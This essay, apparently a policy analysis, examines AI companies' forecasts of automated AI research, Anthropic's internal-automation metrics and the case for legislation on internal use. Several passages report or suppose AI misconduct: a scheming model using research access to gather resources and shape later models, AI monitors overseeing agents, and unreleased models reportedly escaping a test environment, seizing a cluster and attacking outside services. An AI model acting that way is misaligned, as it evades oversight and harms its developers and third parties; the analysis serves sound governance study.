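Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would be built, but didn't promise to build it itself by any date. The company based its forecast on "current research trajectories", and the forecast would have come true if Google had built such a system in 2027. OpenAI's dates for its research intern and researcher were goals for OpenAI itself, so a rival's success would not have met them. The only target in Anthropic's submission is for electricity.

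In practice, the line between a forecast and a target is less sharp. Anthropic was working hard to build such systems, so its forecast was partly a guess about its own progress. It also had better information than most forecasters and more reason to sound optimistic.

To get from this forecast to a concern about internal use, a reader has to add four claims.

1. A system with these abilities could do AI research.
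2. Its developer would have it before anyone else and would put it to work on the next model.
3. The developer could run enough copies, fast enough, to speed up that research a great deal.
4. Progress would then outrun the people who are supposed to check it, both inside the company and outside.

Such a system could probably do AI research, since people do most of that research on computers and Anthropic's definition includes Nobel-level computer science. Its developer would probably use it before anyone else, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

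The great speed-up is harder to establish. It depends on the copies of the AI, which Anthropic had left out, and on having spare chips, because AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their AI assistants. Amodei's footnote suggested a smaller effect than people imagine, which counts against the idea that progress would outrun oversight. A lawmaker who cited the submission in 2025 as evidence of danger from internal use would have gone well beyond what Anthropic wrote. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark testified separately to Congress that year.

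Amodei mentioned the copies again in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the risks of AI, repeated his 2024 definition and asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in about 2027. Fortune (2026) reported his view that this might be the most serious national security threat in a century. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but repeated that it could also be considerably further out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) left out this hedge, as Anthropic's website had, and reported a "strong belief" that the world would face such a country within a year or two.

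### How much of its own code does Claude write?

By 2026 Anthropic could describe how it was already using AI as well as predict what AI would do. It published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

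The 80% figure looks like a drop from Amodei's 90%. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* reports that he had also claimed 90% for a number of companies that Anthropic worked with. Anthropic explained in a footnote that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only production code and misses some of what Claude writes. The lower figure is the better one to use.

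In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company admits is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Neither the code count nor the survey measures how much faster the research goes.

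Faster coding also speeds up only part of a project. Suppose writing code takes half the project's time, and reviewing it, planning and waiting for results take the other half. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the project would go only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic had already run into it, because staff were producing so much code that human review had become a bottleneck.

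### Can Claude do the research as well?

Anthropic's experiments are more informative about this than its counts of code. In one test, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make the code that trains a small AI model run faster without breaking the code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These results show that Claude had become extremely good at reaching a goal that someone else had set and could measure. They do not mean that real training runs got 52 times faster, since the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

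In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents more freedom and asked them to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

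Choosing what to try next is closer to the heart of research, and Anthropic tested that too.

1. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn.
2. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step.
3. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea.

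Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these contests, and Mythos Preview won 64%. But the researcher had gone wrong in every case, so the human choices were rather easy to beat. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Researchers can't tell in advance which kind of moment they are in. If the two kinds were equally common and the 20% figure held for Mythos Preview, it would have the better idea about 42% of the time. That would make it useful for a second opinion, but it would not be a good reason to put Claude in charge.

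Anthropic drew a similar conclusion. It wrote that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and that an AI able to design its own successor did not yet exist and was not inevitable. It thought AI would most likely do most of the development while people set the direction. Scientific American nonetheless described Anthropic as claiming that AI systems may be on the cusp of recursive self-improvement. The phrase "erupted on social media" after the report came out, according to the deeplearning.ai article *RSI Is the New AGI*.

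### What does it mean for Claude to "lead" 26% of the work?

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task without any human involvement. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the levels that matter most here are the two just below the top:

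- At AL3, AI "collaborates". It does large chunks of the work under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

If a training run kept crashing, an engineer at AL3 might tell Claude which logs to read and which fixes to try. At AL4, the engineer would ask Claude to find and fix the fault, and would then review Claude's work.

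Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, so most of it still involved close human direction. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 requires an AI to identify a problem, work out what to do, test a solution and put it into use with no person involved.

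To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then studied how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported these details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

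Anthropic's models rated their own contribution, which is awkward because a Claude rater might overrate Claude's work. It might also miss unrecorded work, such as the hour a researcher spends thinking before typing a one-line prompt. To find out how much this matters, Anthropic could take a random sample of the tasks, ask the people who did them to rate them too, and publish how often they agreed with the model. It does plan to have independent evaluators monitor its key metrics.

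Even with a perfect rater, the jump in the share of tasks that Claude leads, from under 1% to 26%, could overstate how much Claude's abilities improved. A task counts towards the 26% only once it crosses the line between close direction and supervision. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved them all above it by August.

The index also doesn't measure success. Anthropic's 26% is the share of all measured work in which AI takes the lead. OpenAI's estimate that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks is a success rate for work that researchers chose to delegate, so comparing the two numbers won't show which company is ahead.

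Researchers had been asking for figures like these. In January 2026, Georgetown's CSET complained in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed metrics for the extent of automation and for its effects on progress and oversight. Anthropic's index fills some of the gaps in the evidence, but it is also a voluntary release.

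The same release contained some of the most concrete information any company had given about internal use. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 across the billion or so decisions that Anthropic analysed that month. Another system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a human.

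For every flagged transcript that a person looked at, about 2,000 others got only automated review. That may be a sensible use of people's time if the automated checks are reliable, but it means the safety of Anthropic's internal use already depends mostly on AI systems monitoring other AI systems.

### Has the forecast come true?

The evidence Anthropic has published suggests that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" does not exist yet. The part of the company's prediction about long tasks has held up best. In June, Anthropic cited METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours. It expected that AI would become able to do tasks that take a skilled person days during 2026, and tasks that take several weeks only in 2027.

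The rest of the definition has less support. Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up is superhuman, but it is on one narrow task, and the definition requires Nobel-level ability in most disciplines. In June, Anthropic also still described capable robots as something that might follow once AI could improve itself.

Amodei has not declared the forecast fulfilled either. In September he wrote of gaining a year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", but he did not say that it had done so in most fields.

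The deadline for the forecast depends on the version. The version on Anthropic's website will be wrong unless there is a large advance within months, by early 2027. The prediction that someone will build powerful AI during this administration runs until January 2029. The wording in the submission is nearly impossible to refute, because something that "could" happen as soon as 2027 may also happen in 2035. As with OpenAI's intern, nobody has said who will judge whether a system is as good as a Nobel Prize winner.

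Amodei's views have changed most on AI that builds AI, which he now takes more seriously. In 2024 he thought its effect would be smaller than people imagined. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI companies must slow down, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet in fully autonomous form. By November he wanted legal speed limits to prevent the fully autonomous form.

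Anthropic also adopted a small limit of its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds two weeks absurdly short. Two weeks is little time to study a new system, but the limit does restrict internal use, which Anthropic had not mentioned to the White House 20 months earlier.

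### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind also described present use when it announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, reporting gains that the coding agent had already made.

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, joined the argument over slowing down. He said that AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. This recommendation does not show how much of Meta's research the models do.

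## How did policy researchers turn the companies' statements into a case for legislation?

Policy researchers cited the companies' statements mainly to show that automated AI research was a serious prospect. Their case for legislation also needed claims about law, risk and time, most of which rest on other evidence. OpenAI's dates matter most to the claim about time, which is that automated researchers may arrive before a new law can take effect. That claim holds if legislators work at the European Union's pace, but it is much weaker if they work at California's.

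### Who cited what

In April 2025, six months before OpenAI announced its dates, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research published a report with recommendations for AI companies. By August 2026, researchers were addressing Congress. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, urged it to legislate on transparency about automated AI research in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026). In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND proposed policy options in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*. In November, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, published *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026).

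| Work | Company statements | Where they appear | What they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues, April 2025 | Chief executives' forecasts, including "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Introduction and the discussion of urgency | Time to govern internal use is short |
| Kwon and Casper, January 2026 | Both OpenAI dates, and Amodei's remark that Claude helps design the next Claude | Introduction and the section on why internal use matters | Companies want AI for high-stakes internal work |
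| CSET, January 2026 | OpenAI's March 2028 goal | Background | Developers take automated AI research seriously |
| Chan and colleagues, March 2026 | Altman on 2028, with remarks by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic | First paragraph | Companies aim to automate AI research |
| Pistillo, May 2026 revision | Both OpenAI dates, and "a country of geniuses" | Second and third paragraphs | The AI Act's reach over internal use is worth settling |
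| IFP, August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic leaders on 2028 | Introduction | Full automation may be close |
| Sarma and colleagues, October 2026 | Companies' reports of how much code AI writes | Key takeaways | Automation is already under way |

Stix and colleagues relied on the statements more than most policy researchers did. They noted that the heads of AI companies expected artificial general intelligence within four to five years, and that a company racing to build it first has reasons to keep its best systems to itself. They concluded that the "window of policy opportunity" for internal use might soon close. They quoted the phrase "a country of geniuses" from Amodei's 2024 essay and repeated his statement that such AI could arrive "as early as 2026", but left out his remark that it could take much longer.

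Apollo also stretched a statement by Altman when it wrote that, according to him, the most advanced systems will first "join the workforce" behind closed doors. In the sentence Apollo quotes, Altman predicted that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce. He didn't mention whose workforce would come first, so that claim, though plausible, is Apollo's.

Later researchers could cite OpenAI's dates, but most did not rely on them much. Without the dates, Kwon and Casper would still have other examples of high-stakes internal use, such as Elon Musk's statement that the AI model Grok will read every post on his social network to choose what to show users. Pistillo would lose part of his explanation of why the AI Act's scope is important, but none of his legal reasoning. Chan and colleagues could still cite Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, who predicted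 in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away".

CSET's argument depended little on the companies' statements. It held the workshop behind its report in July 2025, three months before OpenAI's livestream. Participants broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI-driven improvements to AI build on one another very rapidly, was possible and warranted preparation. When CSET wrote up the discussions, it added OpenAI's goal to show that an idea "almost unheard of" in many circles was common among developers.

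IFP used the statements as evidence on whether companies are close to fully automating AI research. It also used data on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, Anthropic's experiments, and a simple forecast by METR that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. That is about four years later than the date IFP attributes to the companies' leaders.

### How a goal became an estimate

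Some researchers changed the wording of OpenAI's goal when they repeated it. Altman had said that OpenAI was aiming for March 2028 and might totally fail. Kwon and Casper kept the word "goal", as did CSET. Pistillo wrote that the company had announced it "could achieve" both systems by their target dates. Chan and colleagues wrote that Altman "expects" to have an automated researcher by 2028. IFP described OpenAI and Anthropic leaders as "estimating full AI R&D automation by 2028". None of these passages includes Altman's warning that OpenAI might fail.

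IFP may have had other statements in mind too. But a reader who saw OpenAI's goal only in this form would mistake it for a forecast that all AI research would be automated. An automated researcher that runs large projects under supervision would meet OpenAI's goal and still leave plenty of research to people.

The change does little to weaken the argument in the paper by Chan and colleagues, who only have to show that companies are trying to automate AI research. It is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the date to tell legislators how long they have to act.

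Sarma and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using measurements. Several companies report that AI writes most of their new code, but no system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. These facts are firmer than a target, but they don't show when full automation might come. The Center for American Progress also gave no date when it summarised its case, calling the potential threat "significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively". Nineteen months earlier, Stix and colleagues had spent much of a chapter arguing that time was short.

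### The argument these works share

These researchers each make the case for legislation a little differently, but most use some or all of the following argument.

1. A company that builds an automated AI researcher will use it internally before it releases it.
2. Most legal duties begin at release.
3. Internal use can itself cause serious harm.
4. The companies' dates fall within the time that a law takes to pass and take effect.
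5. So legislators should act now.

Stix and colleagues made nearly all of the case for legislation in April 2025, but they asked policymakers only to assess the problem and work out what steps to take. Kwon and Casper supply much of the detail about legal duties but don't call for any particular law. They hope policymakers will choose deliberately how to treat internal use. Of these works, those from IFP and the Center for American Progress come closest to concluding that legislation is needed.

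### Will the company use an automated researcher first?

The best supported part of the argument is that companies already use models internally before releasing them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. People from frontier AI companies attended CSET's workshop, and CSET reports that private conversations confirmed heavy internal use of AI for research. One company employee described using internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks for training models), far more than he could have made himself.

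Companies have good commercial reasons for this. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. A company that automates their work gains a lead, which then helps it automate more. Its staff also know where its models tend to fail, so they can give the models suitable tasks.

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that internal use may begin only a few weeks before release. AI companies need customers, and METR estimated that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. If models are released two months after staff start using them, a regulator who waits for the release misses only that period of internal use.

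Even in eight weeks, thousands of agents can do a great deal of work, and the model that customers eventually get lacks the permissions the company gave its internal version. Internal models' lead over public ones could also grow. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may hold back more of their best systems to stay ahead of competitors. CSET thinks that if research accelerates, each public model may be further behind the internal one.

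The first answer is convincing, but the second is still a prediction, and OpenAI was still selling new flagship models in the autumn of 2026. Even so, the argument for legislation holds even if the period of internal use is short, provided that serious harm can happen in that time.

### Do legal duties begin at release?

The simple form of this claim was already doubtful when Apollo published its report, since Stix and colleagues themselves found that some definitions of "deploy" explicitly included internal use. It soon became outdated when California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act imposed duties directly on internal use.

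In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, interprets the two laws' mentions of loss of control over AI as indirect references to the dangers of automated AI research. It is therefore no longer accurate, as it was before 2026, to tell legislators that the law ignores internal use.

The claim still fits some proposals, and Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which was introduced in the US Senate on 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53. The bill calls for evaluations of loss of control and of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. But its enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system externally, so a company could use a scheming model in its own research without triggering them.

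For the state laws, researchers' argument that regulators can't independently check what companies report is stronger than their argument about release. CSET adds that the new transparency laws don't focus on indicators of automated AI research. A regulator might receive a careful summary of catastrophic risks and still not learn what share of the research AI is doing.

Ball compares this to a country that requires companies to publish their accounts but has no auditors. In his example, from February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and within 24 hours an AI safety group called The Midas Project accused the company on X of breaking SB 53. Ball declined to judge the accusation because he was advising an organisation writing a report on how California's law was working. He complained that no trusted institution existed to settle the matter, so people argued about it on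 the internet.

Quarterly reporting could also be too slow. In the more modest of Ball's two extreme scenarios for automated AI research, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months. A company might then go through two or three models between summaries.

Extending legal duties to internal use, as California and New York have largely done, addresses the original claim that those duties began only at release. The revised claim is that nobody outside the companies can check, and the remedy for that is to give someone the access and expertise to do so.

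### Can internal use cause serious harm?

Researchers describe two main ways automated AI research could be dangerous even if a company never releases the resulting AI. People could lose track of what happens in the research, or AI could improve too fast for companies and governments to respond.

Chan and colleagues describe the loss of oversight as a gap between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a team produces 150 changes to its code each week and can check 200. If agents raise the number of changes to 1,000, at least 800 go unchecked. If AI tools also let the team check 900, only 100 go unchecked. Automation could widen the gap or nearly close it, depending on whether a company automates checking as quickly as it automates research.

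In the worst case, according to Stix and colleagues, a company unknowingly gives its research to a scheming model. The model could use its access to the company's computers to gather resources and influence later models. Sarma and colleagues add that even without a scheming model, an attacker could subtly influence future systems by compromising a research agent, since these agents have an insider's access to code, data and models.

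The companies acknowledge some of this danger. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. Pistillo cites Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who called letting AI systems train themselves "the ultimate risk". These admissions help people argue for a law, though a company that warns of its technology's dangers is also advertising how powerful that technology is.

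Many people who work with AI see its use in research as a "mundane extension of existing software tools", in CSET's summary of their view, much like moving from paper to spreadsheets. Programmers have been automating parts of their work for decades. They once wrote machine instructions almost line by line, and now programs called compilers translate their code into those instructions. Compilers made programmers much more productive, and legislatures did not have to regulate how companies used them internally.

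Chan and colleagues accept part of the comparison. They note that modern programming languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended, so automation can make a process easier to control. AI agents also leave long records of their work, which a supervisor can inspect more easily than a colleague's thoughts.

But a research agent decides what to write and may have permission to start a training run, whereas a compiler only translates what a programmer has written and very rarely gets it wrong. In July 2026, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. This happened during testing, not ordinary research, but it showed that a model can do harm outside the company before any customer has used it.

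The comparison with tools is a stronger argument against the fear of runaway progress. In February 2026, a commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that does expect an intelligence explosion, wrote under Ball's essay that AI was probably speeding up AI research by less than 50% overall. By August, IFP found mixed evidence of a speed-up. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had set a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration.

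CSET warns that new evidence may not settle the disagreement, because the two camps make different assumptions about how AI research works. Suppose AI does 80% of research tasks next year and progress stays on its current trend. A sceptic would conclude that automation doesn't speed up progress much. A believer would say that the other 20% of tasks are limiting progress, and that it will jump once AI can do those as well.

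Legislators can justify laws on the security and oversight of internal AI agents without settling how much AI will speed up research, because an agent with an insider's access poses a danger even if research doesn't speed up at all. A law to slow research down depends on the more disputed claim that progress would otherwise be too fast for anyone to respond to.

### Do the companies' dates leave time for a law?

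OpenAI's announcement on 28 October 2025 came 10 to 11 months before its date for the intern and 28 to 29 months before its date for the researcher. The table compares these periods with the time three laws took from introduction to taking effect. The fourth column shows when a bill moving at each law's pace would have taken effect if introduced on the day of the announcement. The last column shows roughly when the bill would have to be introduced to take effect by the start of March 2028.

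| Law | Introduction to effect | Months | Effect if introduced on 28 October 2025 | Latest start for March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 | October 2026 | March 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 to January 2027 | 22 | August 2027 | May 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2025 | 51 | January 2030 | December 2023 |
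| EU AI Act, enforcement of those duties | April 2021 to August 2026 | 63 | January 2031 | December 2022 |

The claim that time was short is correct for the intern. Even at California's pace, a bill introduced on the day of the announcement would have taken effect about a month too late. But California had already passed SB 53 by then, and it had been in force for eight months when OpenAI said it had reached its goal, so at least one law covered internal use of the intern.

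For the researcher, whether the claim holds depends on the legislature. At California's pace, a bill could have been in force 16 months before March 2028, and at New York's pace, about six months before. Only the European Union's pace would have been far too slow. When IFP published its report in August 2026, about 19 months remained, which was still enough time for a law at California's pace but no longer enough at New York's.

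These figures probably make legislation look faster than it is, because they come only from bills that became law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier California bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Counting from that bill, California took 23 months to get its law. The European figures, however, may be too high, because the Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during the negotiations.

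Congress's speed is harder to estimate because it hasn't passed a comparable law. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that no bill was close to passing before the midterm elections. If Congress is as slow as the European Union, it needed to start work on a law before either company made the statements researchers now cite.

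The claim that legislators have little time doesn't have to rest on OpenAI's target, which the company may miss. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee that he would guess about a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). By that estimate, if legislators start late, there is a substantial chance that AI research will be automated before they pass a law.

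Legislators would have much more time under METR's forecast for 2032. The 65 months from August 2026 to the start of 2032 would be just enough for a law to become enforceable if it took as long as the European Union's did. Someone who finds METR's forecast more credible than OpenAI's goal could reasonably think there is no emergency.

The more basic problem with counting down to March 2028 is that the date marks a level of ability that a company hopes to reach, and harm may come well before or well after it. The attack on Hugging Face came two months before OpenAI said it had even an automated research intern. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), Ball expected automation to grow throughout 2026 and each company's effective workforce to rise to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. If internal use becomes more dangerous gradually, each month without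 oversight adds some risk, and there is no single date after which a law would be too late.

This makes OpenAI's target dates less important to the argument than they first seem, but it doesn't weaken the case for acting early. A legislator who worries about agents with an insider's access already has a reason to act, whether or not OpenAI meets its March 2028 target.

### Should legislators act now?

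Even if every claim so far is true, legislators should pass a law now only if it would do more good than harm. Ball doubts it would. As of February 2026, he opposed safety and security standards for frontier models because he didn't think policymakers could design good ones. He thought an attempt would very likely make companies' practices worse. He also expected advanced AI to change which standards are possible and which are desirable.

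The pace of AI progress partly supports this objection. IFP reports that the length of software tasks AI can do has been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, task length would grow about ninefold in the 22 months that New York's law took to go from introduction to taking effect. Legislators who wrote detailed technical standards at the start would be regulating models quite unlike those they had studied.

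House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September 2026 that the United States would lose the race with China if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, according to The Straits Times.

IFP argues that waiting may lead to worse laws. If automated AI research causes serious harm, the public will demand action whether or not Congress has prepared. IFP fears that Congress would then adopt blunt measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that rapid progress could push decision-makers towards hasty or unenforceable restrictions. These warnings give legislators who share Johnson's dislike of emergency lawmaking a reason to start early.

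IFP also wants the government to be able to slow the riskiest automated research if necessary, an approach it calls "pacing". Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), a summary of their own report, that this will be impossible without preparation now. They admit they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the drawbacks, so they favour measures that are cheap or that would be useful even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.

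Ball is closer to this position than his opposition to standards suggests. He expected that within a year or two it would be time for independent experts to check whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Early drafts of both state laws required audits, but he thought legislators were probably right to remove the requirement, because the drafts left open who would do the audits and who would assess the auditors. He also warned that the industry might capture the auditors, the cost might keep new companies out, and the checks might become box-ticking.

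The main disagreement is over what a first law should do. Ball's best argument for waiting is that policymakers will know more later, but they will learn much less about internal use if companies decide what to reveal. A law that requires companies to disclose how far they have automated their research, and lets someone check those disclosures, would give legislators the knowledge Ball thinks they lack.

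The case for immediate limits on automated research is weaker, because legislators would have to decide which research is too dangerous and how much automation is too much. IFP proposes thresholds but leaves their levels to later analysis.

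## Is a company's target good evidence of what will happen?

A company's target is good evidence of what it wants and where it will put its money and staff, but weak evidence that it will get the result on time. The outside tests and measurements of 2026 are a better guide to timing. By November, they had made OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher look more plausible than it had a year earlier, though still far from certain.

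### What a target shows

The day after OpenAI announced the dates for its target, The Information wrote that AI able to do AI research had long been the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. This was one reason OpenAI had focused so heavily on its models' coding abilities, so the target described something the company was already working towards.

OpenAI also spent money on automating its research. In July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but think that spending on agents was probably still low compared with spending on researchers and experiments.

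Some of that spending would have happened without a target. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's AI spending per researcher rose sharply in late July, and guessed that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, researchers spent more because they had a better tool.

None of this is strong evidence about the date, since companies that try hard still miss deadlines. An announcement is weak evidence of success if companies that will fail are nearly as likely to make it as those that will succeed. Suppose 90% of companies that will succeed announce a date like OpenAI's, and 60% of those that will fail do too. The announcement then multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, so someone who had put the chance of success at 15% should raise it to about 21%. This change should be smaller the more a company gains from announcing a date.

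### Reasons to discount it

AI companies can gain a lot from announcing optimistic targets. OpenAI announced its dates on the day it opened new ways to raise capital, and Anthropic spent 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* predicted that the sale would be one of the biggest stock-market debuts in history. Investors pay now for a result due in 2028, so a company can benefit from an optimistic date long before anyone can check it.

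A target date may also help a company recruit. The people who could build an automated AI researcher can mostly choose where they work, and many would like to be there when one is built.

Competition adds to the pressure to announce a target, because a company that stays silent after a competitor names a date can look as if it has fallen behind. When Anthropic's June report made recursive self-improvement (RSI) a popular subject, several companies took advantage of the attention, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in its own systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab.

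These incentives matter more when a company judges its own results. OpenAI defined its research intern and then decided that it had met the definition, so it could exaggerate the target without ever having to admit an embarrassing failure.

### Is it just marketing?

A reader commenting on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made this charge bluntly. The reader called Anthropic's marketing people "unprincipled hype-driving hypesters" who wanted to push up the share price before the company's stock-market debut. The reader also mocked Anthropic for using the amount of code its engineers ship to support its claims about self-improvement.

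The complaint about code is fair, and Anthropic concedes that the code count overstates the gain in productivity. The complaint about motive is weaker, because a company concerned about its share price has as much reason to publicise something true as to exaggerate.

One argument for treating the targets as good evidence is that the companies' leaders mean what they say. Mint says that Anthropic's leaders, who have worried about out-of-control AI for years, "seem sincere". It acknowledges that a market leader's call for an option to pause AI development invites cynicism, since any market leader would like its rivals to stop catching up. In Hyperdimensional, Ball asks his readers to assume that the companies are serious about automating research soon and that their staff tell the truth about how much code AI writes.

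Ball's assumption is reasonable, but it only rules out lying. Sincere people are often too optimistic about their own projects, especially when they have spent years on them.

Some of these people have also said things that don't help sell shares. In October 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, both in a personal capacity, wrote a paper on automated AI research with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and others. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they wrote that limited hardware, the difficulty of full automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. They also proposed placing auditors inside the companies. Marketing alone wouldn't explain the doubts, and probably not the proposal for auditors, although a large company may favour rules that smaller rivals can't afford.

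So the objection that these statements are marketing is a good reason to ignore their tone and look for evidence elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the dates are wrong.

### Reasons to give it weight

AI companies have information about their own progress that outsiders don't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used data about models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Anyone who judged Anthropic's progress by its public models therefore missed the most recent progress.

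Some careful outsiders underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI progress. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded from the spring 2026 evidence that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a great deal. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic's staff had been saying for months that progress was speeding up, and METR's estimate was closer to their view than to Greenblatt's.

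A company also loses some credibility if it misses a public date. OpenAI named a month when it could have said "within a few years", which would have been easier to forget. The Indian Express reports that in November 2026 OpenAI was still saying it was "making strong progress" towards March 2028. Repeating a date after a year of work is slightly better evidence than announcing it, because the company has had time to find out whether it was wrong. But the company loses little credibility by missing the date if it can decide afterwards what counts as an automated AI researcher.

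Inside knowledge is the best of these reasons to trust a company's target, but the people who have it also gain the most from sounding confident. Tests by outsiders are therefore more valuable than any further statement from the companies.

### Can agents do research on their own?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a job much like the one OpenAI intends for its automated researcher, using a method they call shadow evaluation.

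1. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, because nobody had published them.
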